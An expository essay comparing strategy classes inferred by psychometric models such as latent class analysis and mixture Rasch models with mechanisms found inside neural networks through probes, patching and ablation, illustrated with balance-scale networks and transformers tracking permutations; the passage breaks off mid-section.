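# Checking psychometric strategy classes against the mechanisms inside AI models

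## Strategy classes from test answers and circuits inside models

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures abilities and attitudes from people's answers to tests. Two people may solve the same items by different methods, and statistical models can use patterns of right and wrong answers alone to sort test-takers into strategy classes, groups that seem to share a method. These classes are hard to check in people because nobody can observe the method directly, and response times and brain imaging provide only indirect evidence. Artificial neural networks can also answer test items, and networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. Researchers can read and change any number inside a network and see what happens to the answer, so they can compare the classes a statistical model infers from answers with the computations that produced those answers.

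### Equal scores, different errors

A test has four subtraction problems. Two of them, 85 − 32 and 67 − 41, need no borrowing, while 52 − 27 and 74 − 38 require it. One pupil gets the first two right but answers 35 and 44 on the borrowing problems. Another gets both borrowing problems right but slips on the other two. Both pupils score two out of four, so their totals do not distinguish them.

The two pupils' errors show how they differ. Both of the first pupil's wrong answers follow from the rule of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column. For 52 − 27, that gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3, hence 35. This rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer only on some inputs. The second pupil evidently knows how to borrow but was careless.

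The borrowing items are diagnostic items, meaning items on which two strategies predict different answers. The heuristic and the full procedure predict the same answers on the plain items, so even a thousand plain items could not show which strategy a pupil uses.

*Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1990) presents a statistical method for the general case where people use different strategies and the analyst sees their responses but not which strategy each person chose. The analyst first uses theory to work out which answers each strategy makes likely, then estimates the probability that a given person used each strategy.

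### Latent class analysis

The simplest model for this purpose is latent class analysis, where "latent" means unobserved. It supposes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that everyone in a group has the same chance of success on a given item. Let x be a test-taker's whole pattern of answers, x_j the answer to item j (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and π_c the share of the population in class c. The probability of the pattern is

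P(x) = Σ_c π_c × Π_j P(x_j | c)

To find the probability of a pattern of answers, one multiplies the chances of the separate answers within each class, then adds up the results over the classes, weighting each by its size. Software fits the model by searching for the class sizes and success chances that make the observed patterns most probable. It usually alternates between computing each person's probability of belonging to each class and re-estimating the sizes and chances from those probabilities. Unless the analyst has built a theory of the strategies into the model, as Mislevy and Verhelst did, the calculation uses no information about strategies, and the analyst interprets the classes afterwards by looking at which items each one fails.

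Once the model has its numbers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to class c:

P(c | x) = π_c P(x | c) / Σ_k π_k P(x | k)

Suppose that class A uses the full procedure and answers each of the four subtractions correctly with probability 0.9. Class B uses the heuristic and answers correctly with probability 0.9 on the plain items and 0.2 on the borrowing items, to allow for lucky guesses. For the pupil who passed the plain items and failed the borrowing items, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 in class A and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184 in class B. If we also suppose that the two classes are equally common, the probability that the pupil belongs to class B is 0.5184 / (0.5184 + 0.0081), or about 0.985.

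| Plain items | Borrowing items | Score | Probability of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right | both wrong | 2 | 0.985 |
| both wrong | both right | 2 | 0.047 |
| both right | one right, one wrong | 3 | 0.640 |
| both right | both right | 4 | 0.047 |

The plain items don't help classify a pupil, because both classes are equally likely to get them right. Each failed borrowing item multiplies the odds of class B by eight, and each correct one divides them by four and a half. If a pupil gets only one of the two borrowing items right, the odds stay close to even. The odds also depend on the class sizes. If class B made up 5% of pupils instead of half, the first pupil's probability of being in it would drop from 0.985 to 0.77.

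Even the probability of 0.985 comes from a model that allows only two classes. A third pupil might borrow correctly in the units column but forget to reduce the tens, answering 35 and 46. Scored as right or wrong, these answers give the same pattern as those of the pupil with the heuristic, so the model puts both pupils in the same class with the same confidence, although they are doing different things. More generally, *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, notes that membership probabilities measure uncertainty under the fitted model and do not establish that the classes correspond to distinct response mechanisms.

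### Adding ability: the mixture Rasch model

Latent class analysis gives everyone in a class the same chances, which is hard to believe of real pupils. Some people who know how to borrow do it reliably and others stumble. A mixture item response model lets people within a class differ in ability, and lets the difficulty of each item differ between classes. Its simplest version is the mixture Rasch model, which Jürgen Rost introduced in 1990. For person i in class c, with ability θ_ic, and item j, with difficulty b_jc in that class, the probability of a right answer is

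P(x_ij = 1 | θ_ic, c) = exp(θ_ic − b_jc) / (1 + exp(θ_ic − b_jc))

A pupil whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a probability of one half of solving it. If a borrowing item has difficulty −1 in class A and 2 in class B, a pupil of ability 1 solves it with probability 0.88 in class A and 0.27 in class B. We get the probability of a whole answer pattern by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers as before, averaging over the distribution of abilities in each class, and then summing over the classes, weighted by size.

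Within a class, higher ability raises the chance of success on every item but doesn't change the items' order of difficulty, so able and weak pupils find the same items hardest. A different order of difficulty marks a different class. *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* describes how some programs take people whose answers fit badly with their class's item difficulties and put them in a new class, which then gets its own difficulties.

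An item's difficulty can be compared between classes only relative to other items, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty in a class leaves every prediction unchanged. "Borrowing items are harder in class B" therefore means that they are harder relative to the plain items, which the analyst assumes are equally hard for both classes. Wallin and Huang show that a wrong assumption of this kind doesn't change how well the model fits the answers, but makes the differences appear on the wrong items.

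The model makes three assumptions that evidence from inside neural networks can test.

Giving each respondent a single strategy class for the whole test assumes that one class fits all of their answers. Children doing simple addition routinely break this assumption. *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (Galyardt, 2012) cites 1987 work by the psychologist Robert Siegler in which children switched between recalling the answer, counting on from one of the numbers, and counting everything from one, and 99% of the children used more than one strategy. A single class label for such a child records at best the mixture of strategies the child tends to use.

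The model also treats classes as discrete. Each pupil is in either A or B, and a probability of 0.6 expresses the analyst's uncertainty about which, rather than placing the pupil three-fifths of the way from one method to the other. If the methods actually lie on a continuum, the model will still divide it into classes.

Finally, among test-takers of the same class and ability, success on one item must not help predict success on another. Psychometricians call this condition local independence. With people, it fails if, for example, one question gives away the answer to the next. A network cannot pick up such hints if it gets each item in a separate run and nothing in it changes between runs. But networks' answers can still break the condition if two items depend on the same component and that component is faulty in only some of the networks, because those networks will tend to get both items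 wrong.

### How many classes?

The analyst seldom knows the number of classes in advance. The usual practice is to fit models with one class, two classes, three classes and so on, and to compare them. A model with more classes can always fit the data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Two indices are standard, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

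AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log N

L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters, and N is the number of test-takers. Analysts choose the model with the lowest value.

AIC and BIC can disagree badly about the number of classes. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, fitted mixture Rasch models to the answers of 369 Korean eighth-graders on 18 multiple-choice mathematics items. Going from one class to four added 60 parameters and lowered −2 log L by about 211. That drop is larger than the AIC penalty for 60 parameters, which is 120, but smaller than the BIC penalty, which is about 355 for 369 pupils. AIC therefore selected four classes and BIC selected one.

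That fit made no assumption about how ability was distributed among the pupils. When Sen refitted the mixture Rasch model by a Bayesian method that assumed a bell curve within each class, the two-class model had the best BIC, with 51% of the pupils in one class and 49% in the other. Sen attributes the second class to the distribution of ability, which was not bell-shaped because most of the Korean pupils were strong and a long tail were weaker. The two classes therefore need not reflect two ways of doing mathematics.

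The items also differed in how sharply they separated strong pupils from weak ones. The Rasch model does not allow for such differences, which gives a rival and equally mundane explanation. Sen cites an earlier result by Alexeev, Templin and Cohen in which one unusually sharp item was enough to produce a false second class. When Sen used models that let items differ in sharpness, both indices again indicated one class.

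### Why a fitted class need not be a real group

Nobody knows the true number of classes among real pupils, so Sen also ran simulations in which every data set came from a single class and any second class was therefore false. With ten items, 2,000 simulated test-takers and strongly skewed ability, BIC correctly favoured one class over two in only 2 to 15 of the 50 data sets per condition, depending on the shape of the distribution. With milder skew or none, it did so in 31 to 35. With 28 items, it did so in at least 45 under every one of those distributions.

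With ten items and the same strong skew, BIC was right 36 to 42 times with 600 test-takers but less often with 2,000. This is probably because a larger sample makes the departure from a bell curve clearer, and this model can fit the departure only by adding a class. The same problem could affect studies that test thousands of AI models on a short set of items.

A mixture of bell curves can approximate almost any shape, which is a legitimate use of it. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, which deals with models of change over time, points out that researchers use the same fit statistics whether they are looking for real subgroups or only approximating an odd shape, and that the classes deserve a substantive meaning only in the first case. Sometimes no statistic can tell the two cases apart. Wallin and Huang show that two classes with identical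 item difficulties and different distributions of ability predict exactly the same answers as one class with a lumpy distribution of ability. Item difficulties that differ between classes are better evidence of a difference in method, but they are not proof, because a second ability left out of the statistical model can produce the same pattern.

Some researchers therefore call for evidence from outside the answers. Wallin and Huang (2026) write in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* that the substantive meaning of inferred classes "requires external validation". They reasonably add that classes can be useful without a clear meaning, since ignoring the differences between respondents may bias the estimates of their traits. That justifies using classes to get accurate scores, but not to learn how respondents solved the items. *Understanding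 when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* uses simulation to find out when a class of careless respondents can be separated at all, then looks for new empirical evidence that the class consists of careless respondents.

### What researchers can learn from inside a network

For a neural network, the outside evidence can be the computation itself. A network turns an input into an answer through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, and the numbers they produce for a particular input are called activations. The mechanism behind an answer is the internal computation that causes it, described at a stated level of detail. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers have found to carry out a given task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys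 the methods for finding circuits and testing claims about them. These methods differ a good deal in what researchers can prove with them.

Suppose a network has learned to subtract two-digit numbers, and researchers want to know whether it borrows or uses the smaller-from-larger heuristic. They might begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's activations. This probe could detect whether the lower units digit is larger than the upper one, which is exactly when a subtraction needs borrowing. If the probe succeeds on new problems, that information is present in the network.

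A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the target quantity, and a sufficiently complex probe can compute the quantity itself. As a partial safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much worse it does. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses but do not count probing alone as mechanistic evidence. In the subtraction example, even a perfect probe would help little, because the heuristic also depends on which digit is larger. The probe could succeed on both a network that borrows and one that does not.

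Activation patching goes further, because it changes something. Researchers run the network on one problem, replace the activity of a chosen component with its activity from another problem, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If S is the component and M a score such as the strength of the network's preference for the right answer, the effect of S on input x is

effect of S = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

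Suppose a network is solving 74 − 38 = 36, and one component's activation is replaced with its activation from 79 − 38 = 41, which needs no borrowing. If the component carries the borrowing signal to the tens column, the patched network should stop reducing the tens and answer 46. If it answers 41, the component carries something closer to the whole result. In a network that runs the heuristic, no patch from 79 − 38 should change the tens digit, because the heuristic handles each column separately and both problems have the same tens column. The two mechanisms should therefore lead to different results under patching, much as they lead to different answers on a diagnostic item.

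Ablation is less precise. Researchers switch a component off, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and see which answers get worse. If the model now gets the borrowing items wrong but still gets the plain items right, the component was necessary for borrowing. To test whether a circuit is also sufficient, they keep the circuit intact, replace the activity everywhere else with activity from a reference run, and check whether the behaviour remains.

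Unlike a probe alone, patching and ablation support causal claims. Researchers can use a probe in a causal test by erasing the information it reads and measuring how much worse the answers get. If the answers don't get worse, that proves little, because networks often have other routes to the same result. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. So a mechanism, like a latent class, is an inference. It can be incomplete, though it rests on much stronger evidence than a latent class does.

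How networks are grouped by mechanism also depends on researchers' choices. Two networks may follow the same algorithm but encode numbers differently, so they belong in the same group only if researchers compare algorithms rather than encodings. Researchers also often average the effects of their interventions over many inputs to obtain one circuit for the whole task. If the network switches methods from problem to problem, the average can hide this, just as a single class label hides it in a child who sometimes counts and sometimes remembers the answer.

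### The comparison

A full test would give the same items to a population of networks. A mixture item response model would sort the networks into classes by their answers alone. Separately, researchers would use patching and ablation to group the same networks by mechanism, at a level of detail fixed in advance, and then compare the two groupings. One class might contain two mechanisms, as happened with the pupil who forgets to reduce the tens and the pupil who uses the heuristic. Or two classes might share one mechanism and differ only in how reliably it works.

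No published study appears to have done all of this. Among existing studies of networks, some have the population needed for the test, some have the diagnostic items and some have the circuits. The question for each is whether the classes inferred from answers match the groups found by looking inside the networks.

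## Neural networks on the balance-scale task

Psychologists have studied children's reasoning with a simple balance scale since the 1950s, and in the late 1980s they began to train small neural networks on the same problems. This is the oldest case that bears on the comparison. Some researchers fitted latent classes to the networks' answers, and others analyzed a trained network to work out what its units were doing. Nobody appears to have done both with the same networks.

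### The task and Siegler's rules

The scale has a row of evenly spaced pegs on each side of its pivot. An experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, holds the arms still, and asks which side would go down if the arms were free, or whether the scale would balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. This product is called torque, and the side with more torque goes down. Three weights on the second peg have a torque of 6, so they balance two weights on the third peg on the other side.

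In 1976 Robert Siegler proposed that children solve balance-scale problems by one of four rules. Under Rule I, the child considers only the number of weights on each side. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both, but guesses or improvises when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Under Rule IV, the child calculates and compares the torque on each side.

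Siegler used six types of item to tell the rules apart. *A Network Interpretation Approach to the Balance Scale Task* (Zimmerman, 1999) gives the percentage of correct answers each rule should produce. In the examples below, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg.

| Item type | Example, left and right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
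| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 1, 3 at 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 5 at 2, 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

On a test with four items of each type, Rule II gives 16 correct answers out of 24, and Rule III also gives 16 on average. Scores on the conflict-weight items can distinguish the two rules even though total scores cannot, because a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at those items.

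Siegler compared each child's answers with the predictions of the four rules and assigned the child to a rule if enough answers matched. This threshold is arbitrary, and the result also depends on the items. Zimmerman had undergraduates answer every problem possible with five pegs and five weights, then scored them by Siegler's method on several smaller sets of items. The rule assigned to a student could change with the set and with the order in which the scorer checked the rules.

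### Latent classes for pupils and for a network

Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, proposed replacing the arbitrary threshold with a statistical test of how many rules are needed to explain the answers, and which ones. They used data from an earlier study in which 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8 answered 25 items, five of each of Siegler's types except the plain balance items.

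Latent class models fitted the pupils' answers. Some of the classes differed from Siegler's rules, no class of pupils used torque, and the rules of the transitional period were hard to identify. The same two psychologists later tested 805 people aged 5 to 19. *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task* reports that they again found classes that looked like rules, and that the rules differed by age.

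Their 1997 paper also analysed answers from a simulated network that the psychologist James McClelland had published in 1989. The network has 20 input units. For each side of the scale, five units represent the number of weights, from one to five, and five represent which peg the weights are on, which allows 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 problems. The weight inputs feed two hidden units, the distance inputs feed two others, and two output units combine the results. A high value on one output means that its side goes down, and middling values on both mean balance. McClelland trained the network mostly on problems with equal distances because he assumed that children mostly meet cases where only weight matters. Under Siegler's scoring, the network went through stages similar to the children's, but it never settled on Rule IV.

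Latent class models did not fit the network's answers. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not characterise its behaviour.

A simplified version of the network shows how a respondent can look as if it follows rules and still fit no set of classes. Let the network compute

score = 3 × (weights on the left − weights on the right) + b × (distance on the left − distance on the right)

and answer "left" if the score is above 0.5, "right" if it is below −0.5, and "balance" otherwise. The number b stands for the strength of the distance connections, which grows during training.

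At b = 0.1, even the largest difference in distance, four pegs, contributes only 0.4, so the network classifies every distance item as balanced and follows Rule I on all 625 problems. At b = 0.6, a difference of one peg is enough to change the answer when the weights are equal, but one extra weight still outweighs a difference of four pegs, since 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The network therefore follows Rule II on all 625 problems. At b = 0.2, it gets distance items right when the difference is three or four pegs and wrong when it is one or two, which matches neither rule. The network performs the same calculation at every value of b. A latent class analysis of networks with many values of b would have to divide this continuum into classes. Psychologists have applied the same idea to children, and *The balance-scale task revisited* (2015) compares statistical models of rules and of weighted sums.

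### Gradual change that looks like stages

Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (2009), tested this idea against data from children. In 2001, Jansen and van der Maas had published an experiment with 314 children aged six to ten, and took the results as evidence that children jump from Rule I to Rule II. In one part, a child using Rule I would score one out of five and a child using Rule II would score four. Most of the children scored one or four, and only 13% scored two or three.

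Schapiro and McClelland trained 30 copies of McClelland's network from different random starting points and tested each copy after each of 56 rounds of training, for a total of 1,680 test sessions. The network contains no rules, and its connections change in small steps, but its scores still clustered at one and four, with about 20% of sessions at two or three.

The 2001 experiment also included a series of distance items in which the difference between the two distances grew and then shrank. Some children began to answer correctly when the difference was large enough and stayed correct as it shrank, which Jansen and van der Maas called a sudden jump. Others went back to the wrong answer, but at a smaller difference than where they had first succeeded, a pattern known as hysteresis. The original network could show neither pattern because nothing in it changed during a test. Schapiro and McClelland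 therefore added a little random noise and a form of attention. After each item, the network adjusted how strongly its weight units and its distance units responded, in whichever direction made its last answer more definite.

With these additions, 5.2% of the network's sessions showed a sudden jump and 2.0% showed hysteresis, compared with 8.3% and 2.2% among the children. Most of the jumps were small in both groups. The most common jump was to fail when the distances differed by one peg, succeed when they differed by two, and then succeed when the difference returned to one. A slight increase in an already moderate sensitivity to distance would produce this pattern.

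The network does not fully match the children's results. Children took the test of five scored items twice, and of those who scored one the first time and then improved, 37% scored four the second time, compared with 11% of such sessions in the network. Eleven of the 314 children also made a sudden jump only when the distances differed by four or five pegs, which the network never did. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules and change them abruptly, but their simulation shows that two clusters of scores, and even sudden jumps, can come from one mechanism that changes gradually.

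They chose not to use latent class analysis, and their Appendix A gives a reason that has nothing to do with networks. To limit the number of quantities to estimate, an analyst usually requires some items to have the same chance of success within a class. In the 2001 study, Jansen and van der Maas fitted three classes to the first test and four to the second, with different requirements of this kind. They named a class in each test "Rule II", but the two classes had different chances of success on the same kinds of item. Schapiro and McClelland re-sorted the children with one set of classes for both tests:

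| Classes used | Children in Rule II, first test | Children in Rule II, second test |
|---|---|---|
| A separate set for each test | 39% | 32% |
| The first test's classes for both | 39% | 50% |
| The second test's classes for both | 24% | 32% |

Rule II seems to lose children between the tests when the analysis uses separate sets of classes, but it gains them with either common set, which agrees with the rise in the children's scores. The apparent loss comes from comparing classes that share only a name, and an analyst can avoid it by holding the classes fixed. The requirement of equal chances is harder to defend. Children do better when the two torques are further apart (the torque difference effect), so distance items are not interchangeable for a child or a network that is partly sensitive to distance.

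### The 2007 exchange

By then the argument had moved to networks trained by cascade-correlation, a method that starts with the inputs connected directly to the outputs and adds hidden units one at a time, whenever learning stalls. *A Cascade-Correlation Model of Balance Scale Phenomena* (Shultz and Schmidt, 1991) had used this method to model children's development on the balance scale. By Zimmerman's account, Shultz and Schmidt trained 16 networks and scored them much as Siegler scored children. Eleven networks went through all four rules in order, two stopped at Rule III, one never got past Rule II, and two skipped a rule. One of the two that skipped a rule later fell back from Rule IV. Nine networks added one hidden unit, six added two, and one added three.

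Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, replicated and extended the cascade-correlation work and examined the networks' answers with multi-group latent class analysis. This version of the method analyses several groups of respondents together to check whether the same classes appear in each. In the networks' answers, they found some of the rules that people use, other rules that nobody had seen in people, and strong evidence that the networks could not master torque.

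The objection from Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, concerned the unfamiliar rules. They argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small classes that are unreliable and hard to interpret. They documented this in networks, artificial data and earlier psychological research, and recommended that researchers discount such classes. They added that researchers preoccupied with rules neglect phenomena that rules do not explain. On torque, they conjectured that simple extensions of the network would reach Rule IV.

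In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) replied with new simulations in which latent class analysis reliably detected small classes. They also pointed out that Siegler's scoring is close to a very restricted latent class analysis. That seems right, since Siegler in effect fixed the classes and their answers in advance and only assigned children to them. Replacing latent class analysis with Siegler's method would therefore keep the assumption of discrete classes but remove the means of testing it. They also stressed that the networks had trouble with balance items, which even children who use Rule I answer correctly.

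The two findings about small classes do not obviously contradict each other, because a method can detect every small class that exists and also report some that don't. Simulations with artificial data help measure both tendencies, but they cannot show whether the trained networks in a particular small class share a procedure.

*Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task* (Dandurand and Shultz, 2009) supports the conjecture about torque. It used knowledge-based cascade-correlation, a variant in which a network can recruit whole networks as well as single units. The networks went through all four of the children's stages and ended with what the paper calls a genuine torque rule. The criterion was success on problems that only a comparison of torques can solve.

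### Inside a network that answers every problem correctly

In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, Dawson and Zimmerman (2003) trained a network to give the right answers and then tried to find out how it did so. They were not trying to reproduce children's stages. The network had 20 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, with every input connected to every hidden unit. After 4,120 passes through the 625 problems, it answered all of them correctly. Given only these answers, a statistical model would put the network in the same class as a perfect user of Rule IV.

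Each hidden unit in this network multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds the results to get its net input. A bell-shaped curve then converts the net input into activity, so the unit responds strongly when the net input is close to one particular value and hardly at all when the net input is far from that value.

Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that the hidden units could not be computing torque, because a unit that only adds its inputs cannot multiply a number of weights by a distance. They suspected that the units used a simpler rule other researchers had proposed for people, which adds the number of weights to the distance on each side and picks the side with the larger sum. They calculated each hidden unit's net input for all 625 problems and correlated it with both rules. The absolute correlations were 0.92, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92 with torque, and 0.97,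 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97 with the additive rule. Zimmerman traced one unit's lower correlations to a single outlying problem, without which they were also 0.92 and 0.97. Dawson and Zimmerman concluded that the units were computing the additive rule and that this rule solves all 625 problems.

Zimmerman's earlier thesis, on the same network, reports that adding weight and distance on each side solves 573 of the 625 problems and fails on the other 52. One of the failures has 5 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 weights at distance 3 on the right. The torques are 5 and 6, so the right side goes down. The sums are 6 and 5, so the additive rule picks the left. The network answered this problem correctly.

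The hidden units therefore cannot have been computing the plain additive rule. If they received only the difference between the two sums, they would get the same signal from 5 at 1 against 2 at 3 as from 3 at 2 against 2 at 2, where the sums are 5 and 4 and the left side really does go down. The network would then have to give both problems the same answer, whatever the later units did with the signal.

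The solution probably lies in the inputs. Each number of weights and each peg switches on its own inputs, so training can attach any value to "two weights" or "the fifth peg". A hidden unit adds one value for the weights and one for the peg, but those values need not be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If they are proportional to logarithms, adding them has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers:

log(weight × distance) = log(weight) + log(distance)

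With natural logarithms, five weights at distance 1 on the left give 1.61 + 0 = 1.61, and two weights at distance 3 on the right give 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. The right side correctly has the larger sum, since its torque is also larger (6 versus 5).

Dawson and Zimmerman do not consider this possibility, but their correlations fit it. The 625 problems contain every combination of weights and pegs exactly once, so one can calculate the correlations each mechanism would produce.

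| What a hidden unit's net input follows | Correlation with the additive rule | Correlation with torque |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sums | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the torques | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Difference between the logarithms of the torques | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Measured in the network, without the outlier | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The connection strengths that Zimmerman reports also suggest that the network adds the logarithms of weight and distance. If it added the weights and distances themselves, moving from the first peg to the fifth would change a unit's net input four times as much as going from one weight to two. If it added their logarithms, the ratio would be log 5 / log 2, or about 2.32. The reported strengths for the right side of the scale give ratios between 2.26 and 2.34 in all four hidden units. The strengths are rounded and cover only a few of the connections,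 and nobody switched units off or patched them to confirm the mechanism. But every signal in this network has to pass through the four hidden units, so their net inputs are much better evidence than a probe would be in a network with many routes to the answer.

Two of the four units have weak connections and respond over a wide range, one when the left side is heavier and the other when the right side is. The other two have connections roughly five and nine times as strong. A small change in the ratio of the torques moves them a long way along their bell curves, so they respond only when the scale is balanced or nearly so. In the problems with the largest differences to the left, one of the weakly connected units has an average activity of 0.84 and the other three units are inactive. Near balance, the combined activity of the two strongly connected units distinguishes the outcomes. Their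 average activities are 0.80 and 0.02 when the scale tips narrowly to the left, 0.84 and 0.54 when it balances, and 0.31 and 0.71 when it tips narrowly to the right. Dawson and Zimmerman compare this to vision, where cells with large overlapping fields can together locate a point more precisely than any one cell could.

They also sorted the 625 problems by the hidden-unit activity each one produced. Seven groups, three for left, three for right and one for balance, were enough to separate problems with different answers. The groups followed the size of the torque difference rather than Siegler's item types. A weight item and a conflict-weight item could fall in the same group, although in Siegler's theory children reach those two answers by different steps.

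This network belongs with the users of Rule IV when strategies are grouped by algorithm, because both compare torques. Their detailed steps differ in that a pupil who has learned the formula multiplies two numbers on each side, while the network adds learned values.

Zimmerman then trained networks on only the 573 problems that adding can solve. They learned in about 104 passes on average instead of about 4,092, and could learn with three hidden units instead of four. In one of the three-unit networks, each hidden unit's activities fell into separate bands that followed the difference between the sums. One unit had 15 bands for the 17 possible differences, and each band held a single difference except the one for the largest differences. The network trained on all 625 problems had no such bands. The three-unit network therefore seems to use the additive rule.

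The two networks agree on the 573 problems but appear to solve them differently. Only the remaining 52 problems are diagnostic, and test makers have not always taken care to include them. Zimmerman found seven in the 25-item test that Jansen and van der Maas used, but only three in the 24-item test on which McClelland's network progressed through its stages. Someone who always added weight and distance would get 21 of those 24 items right.

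### How inspection could have helped in 2007

Quinlan and colleagues inferred from answers that cascade-correlation networks could not master torque. Examining the connections would have shown how the networks fell short. The 1991 networks received the number of weights and the peg on each side as plain numbers from one to five, not through separate inputs. Until such a network adds a hidden unit, it can only compare weighted sums of those numbers, so it can reach the additive rule at best. Only hidden units can bend the scale towards a logarithm, and most of the 1991 networks had just one.

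Researchers could have measured how much each extra weight and each extra peg changed the output. In a network that compares torques, the fifth weight should change the output much less than the second. A network in which both change it equally would fail on problems where adding weight and distance gives the wrong answer, however long it trained, unless it added more hidden units. With this measurement, Quinlan and colleagues could have explained the failure, and Shultz and Takane would have known which extension to try.

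The unfamiliar rules raise a different problem, because a class that looks like a new rule may be only part of a continuum. In the simplified network above, the setting b = 0.2 produces correct answers when the distances differ by three or four pegs and wrong answers when they differ by less. A latent class analysis might well produce a small class with this profile, and a psychologist might describe it as a new rule, "notice distance only when the difference is large". To check, researchers could slightly strengthen the distance connections of the networks in this class and test them again. If the networks move gradually into the Rule II class, with no point at which the calculation changes, Shultz and Takane would be right to discount the class.

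The members of a small class might instead share a hidden unit that does the same job in each of them and that other networks lack. If switching it off removed the unusual answers, Quinlan and colleagues would have found a real procedure that children do not use. The size of the class would not matter, since even three networks out of a hundred can share a mechanism. Shultz and Schmidt had already analysed the structure of their networks in 1991 and found that sensitivity to distance grew during training. That supports a continuous transition from Rule I to Rule II, but it leaves open what happens in the small classes.

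Inspecting the networks could also have explained the errors on balance items that van der Maas and colleagues emphasised. These items are the easiest for a child who uses Rule I, because the two sides look the same. But a network that adds up signals has to make the left side cancel the right, so the connections on one side must mirror those on the other. They nearly do in Dawson and Zimmerman's network, where the first pegs on the left and right, for example, contribute +2.0 and −2.0 to one of the strongly connected units. If the connections mirror each other less exactly, the network predicts that the same side will go down on many balanced problems, and a latent class analysis could mistake this bias for a rule. Researchers could check by averaging the sizes of the corresponding left and right connections and running the items again. If the errors disappeared, the networks in that class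 would differ from the others only in how closely their left and right connections match.

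## Transformers that track permutations by two different procedures

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) sorted models by both their answers and their internal activity, which provides much of what the balance-scale studies lacked. They trained language models to track a row of objects through a series of rearrangements, and the models learned one of two procedures. The order of the training data alone could determine which one a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas did not fit a latent class model, but their results and later work on the same task make it possible to estimate what such a model would recover.

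### Permutations and parity

Li and colleagues write a rearrangement, or permutation, of five objects as five digits that give the new positions of the first object, the second object and so on. If the objects start in the order A B C D E, the permutation 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, which gives D B C A E. If 12534 comes next, the third object in this new row moves to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, which gives D B A E C. Applying one permutation after another is called composing them. Here the result is the single permutation 32514, which moves A to position 3, B to position 2 and so on.

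The model reads a sequence of permutations of five objects and, after each one, has to give the objects' current order, which Li and colleagues call the state. There are 120 possible orders. They also used a version with three objects, which has six.

A permutation's parity is odd or even, depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes. The permutation 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 12534 takes two, so it is even. Applying 42315 and then 12534 gives 32514, which takes three swaps, so it is odd. The parity of a long sequence can be found by counting the odd permutations in any order. The final state does depend on the order, so if 12534 comes first and 42315 second, the row ends as E B D A C.

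Half of the 120 orders are even and half are odd, so parity alone leaves 60 possible orders. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that parity is the most a model can determine with certainty if it ignores the sequence in which the permutations come. This makes parity an obvious heuristic for a network to learn.

### Four candidate procedures

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a sequence in layers. Each layer updates the activity at every position, and parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Li and colleagues listed four procedures that a transformer might use to track permutations and worked out what results each would produce under two kinds of measurement.

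One was a form of activation patching called prefix patching. The researchers take a sequence and a corrupted copy in which only the first permutation is different. They run the model on the corrupted copy but, at one chosen layer, overwrite the activity at every position up to some point with activity from the original run. They then measure how far the answer returns to the original one:

restoration = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_original − D_corrupted)

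D is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means the overwritten positions held all the information about the first permutation that the model still used, and 0 means they held none of it. The other measurement used probes trained at each layer to predict the state or its parity.

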